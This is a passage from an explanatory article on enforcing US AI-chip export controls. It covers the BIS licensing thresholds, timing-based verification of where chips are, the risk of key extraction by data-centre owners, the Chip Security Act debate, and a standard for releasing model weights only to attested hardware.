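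"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the number of bits it handles in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. BIS counts linked data centres as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work among them. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. Data centres already serving these customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The threshold could still change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January.

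The rule depends on where the customer is based. In guidance from May, BIS (2026) had already reminded exporters that some chips need a licence because of where the buyer is headquartered, even if they are going to another country. A chip can therefore be at its documented location and still be used by a customer who needs a licence.

Location matters too, because smugglers can move chips after delivery. The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because BIS sees a risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Qualifying US-headquartered buyers are exempt.

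### Asking a chip where it is

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that AI chips are reaching countries barred from having them, including China, though nobody knows how many. Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman from Illinois, has described a data centre in Singapore that Nvidia inspected and found in order, but that was empty when the inspectors returned a week or two later.

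*Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) proposes verifying chips' locations electronically, using a small trusted device at a known location in each data centre. The device would send a fresh challenge to each chip in turn, and the chip would sign it with a secret key built in at the factory and send it back. If the reply arrives within 10 microseconds, the chip must be within 1.5 kilometres, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time. Manufacturers and distributors would keep a register of where each chip belongs and report any that moved.

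This is distance bounding with a generous tolerance. Foster's time limit would be far too short for a payment card to complete its encryption, but AI chips are much faster and already sit on very fast networks. The harder problem is trusting the device that takes the measurement. Foster suggested that a centrally managed iPhone might work, since satellites can locate it and its software is hard to tamper with. But the iPhone would be in the data centre owner's building, where the owner could try to tamper with it undisturbed.

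Foster also described licences that expire. A chip would check at start-up whether it had a valid licence, perhaps one lasting six months, and would not run without it. Smuggled chips would therefore become useless once their licences expired. Several countries could share control, so that at least four out of six would have to agree to issue a licence. Foster wanted the government to study the idea before requiring it, partly because it works only if the owner can't bypass the start-up check.

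### Telling one country from another

If a location check only has to establish which country a chip is in, servers at known places can send the challenge over the internet and time the answer, without equipment inside the data centre. The distance-bounding formula used for cards then gives these limits, adjusted because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum.

| Round trip | Greatest distance in a vacuum | Greatest distance in optical fibre |
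|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 1.5 km | 1 km |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

The vacuum figure is safer because part of the route might be a radio link, which is faster than fibre. The verifier should also not subtract the chip's expected signing time. Leaving it in makes the limit looser, but prevents an owner from cheating by speeding up the signature.

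If a server in Singapore receives a correct answer after one millisecond, the chip is within 150 kilometres, a range that includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia but not China. Any answer within 13 milliseconds would rule out the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A one-millisecond answer to a server in Hanoi would not rule out China, because the Chinese border is within 150 kilometres of the city.

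A limit of 150 kilometres would be useless for an identity card, since the attacker may live in the same city as the victim. Even reliably knowing which country the card is in would not help a bank much, because the holder may be abroad for good reasons. Location is more useful for chips, because export law distinguishes between countries and a chip in a data centre should stay where it is.

Irregular network delays also matter less for a chip than for a card. A card login lasts a few seconds, but a verifier can test a chip repeatedly for months and keep only the fastest answer. Congestion only adds delay, so it can make a nearby chip seem distant but not the reverse. If the owner has moved the chip to China and forwards its answers through a computer in Singapore, the extra distance still delays even the fastest answer.

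This is why IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from a US think tank, favours timing over satellite positioning. Timing is much less precise but harder to fake, and IAPS considered it precise enough to enforce export controls. IAPS also thought chipmakers could add such a check relatively cheaply through software alone, and that the check would work better alongside a central register of chips.

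A chip that answers slowly may have moved, or the network may be busy. One that doesn't answer may have been smuggled or just switched off. CSET therefore recommends using timing to produce leads and sending inspectors to follow them up. It concludes that this combination is the most feasible of the methods it compared and would improve enforcement at an affordable but significant cost. It also warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

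Even a perfect location check would not identify the customer. A chip in Singapore returns the same result whether a local university or a Chinese AI developer is renting it. Enforcing the November rule would still require the supplier or the data centre to identify the customer and its owners.

### When the owner is the adversary

In the published attacks on identity cards, the attacker had brief access to the card, usually while it lay on a reader. The holder wanted the card to stay secure and could report it lost. A data-centre owner, by contrast, may be the attacker. The owner keeps the chips for years, decides who enters the building, and can hire specialists to examine the chips.

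Key extraction is a more serious threat when the attacker owns the hardware. A thief has to get hold of a YubiKey before copying its keys with EUCLEAK, whereas a data-centre owner already has thousands of chips to practise on. The equipment may also be cheap compared with the chips.

Remote attestation requires the verifier to know that the intended device is answering, but a valid signature proves only that the responder has the right key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that current location checks rely on keys stored on the chip, which someone with physical access might be able to extract. If they did, a timing check would measure the distance to whatever device was using the key, even if the chip were elsewhere.

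Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. This is promising, but an inspector would need to know how it performs at scale. If it failed to recognise one chip in a thousand, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce 100 false alarms. Small tests also can't establish whether a determined owner could imitate these characteristics.

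Chips have an advantage over German identity cards, which share a key across a whole generation to protect privacy. Each chip can have its own key and register entry, so an attacker who extracts one chip's key can impersonate only that chip. Inspectors can also visit a data centre and look at the hardware.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster is a cosponsor of the House bill. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original version as requiring advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with the chips.

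The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the bill in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require mechanisms that can reliably detect diversion, as far as practicable. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections, timing-based location checks, and attestations from companies. The department could choose a weak option such as attestation, which relies on the company's word and offers little assurance if the company is the smuggler.

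Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced. Rehman has no legal background, but the point is a good one, because an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can have the right chips in place that day.

The bill also rules out requiring features that could impair a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", as quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund. Foster's expiring licences would stop a chip from working, so the government probably could not require them under this bill.

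Chipmakers have disputed whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but his account fits the findings of CSET and IAPS better than the association's position does.

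Nvidia has a commercial reason to be wary of location verification even if tracking is easy. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the proposals appear to have made Chinese authorities more suspicious of Nvidia's chips. A timing check doesn't need a backdoor or a kill switch, but foreign customers may doubt that a chip that reports to the US government does nothing else.

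Hoefer argues in Tech Policy Press that tracking would burden trusted US companies and create new vulnerabilities. He prefers better customer vetting and closer oversight of resellers and cloud services. Those measures suit the November rule, which depends on who the customer is. They are less useful against a buyer who passes the vetting and then ships the chips to China, which is the kind of buyer a location check is mainly meant to catch.

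Congress may soon settle part of the argument, as negotiators have included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports in the annual defence bill, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of reports by the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December and was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers still to come. The negotiators may have changed details of the text passed in committee in March.

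### Releasing a model only to approved hardware

AI companies can also use attestation for their own purposes. Some customers want to run a model in a data centre they control, so the developer has to give them the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer then has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it.

OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published an open standard for this situation in September 2026, called the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how it works. The developer delivers the weights in encrypted form and specifies the conditions under which a machine may decrypt them. Before the machine can run the model, it asks a server called a key broker for a single-use challenge. The machine's processor, and its AI chip if the developer requires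 this, then produce a signed attestation. In simplified form, it is

σ = Sign(SK, c ‖ m ‖ PK)

SK is the hardware's secret key, c is the challenge, m is a measurement of the running software, and PK is a temporary public key for this launch. The broker verifies the signature and certificates, checks that nobody has revoked the certificates, and compares the measurement with the developer's conditions. If every check passes, it encrypts the decryption key so that only this launch can use it. An old attestation fails because its challenge is out of date.

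OPAQUE's platform chief, Imran Siddique, said that "WCM protects the model from the customer." The customer may own or rent the hardware, so the threat model is the same as for a smuggled chip. The developer can withdraw access if the customer no longer meets the conditions, but it can't take back weights already copied out of the protected environment.

The public demonstration doesn't test the protection, because it runs the broker and the customer's machine as a single ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 checks also uses synthetic certificates and leaves out the cryptographic verification of AI chips. Passing it means the software follows the protocol's logic. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. That is better evidence that real hardware can take part, but it doesn't show that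 the hardware would resist an attack by its owner.

Pogorelec notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is authorised or an attacker has extracted it from the hardware. OPAQUE acknowledges this and cites published research on physical attacks. A developer who releases weights under the standard therefore still has to decide how far to trust the customer who controls the building. The developer also has to consider who will use the model there, because the broker approves only the machine and its software, and the users may change every day.
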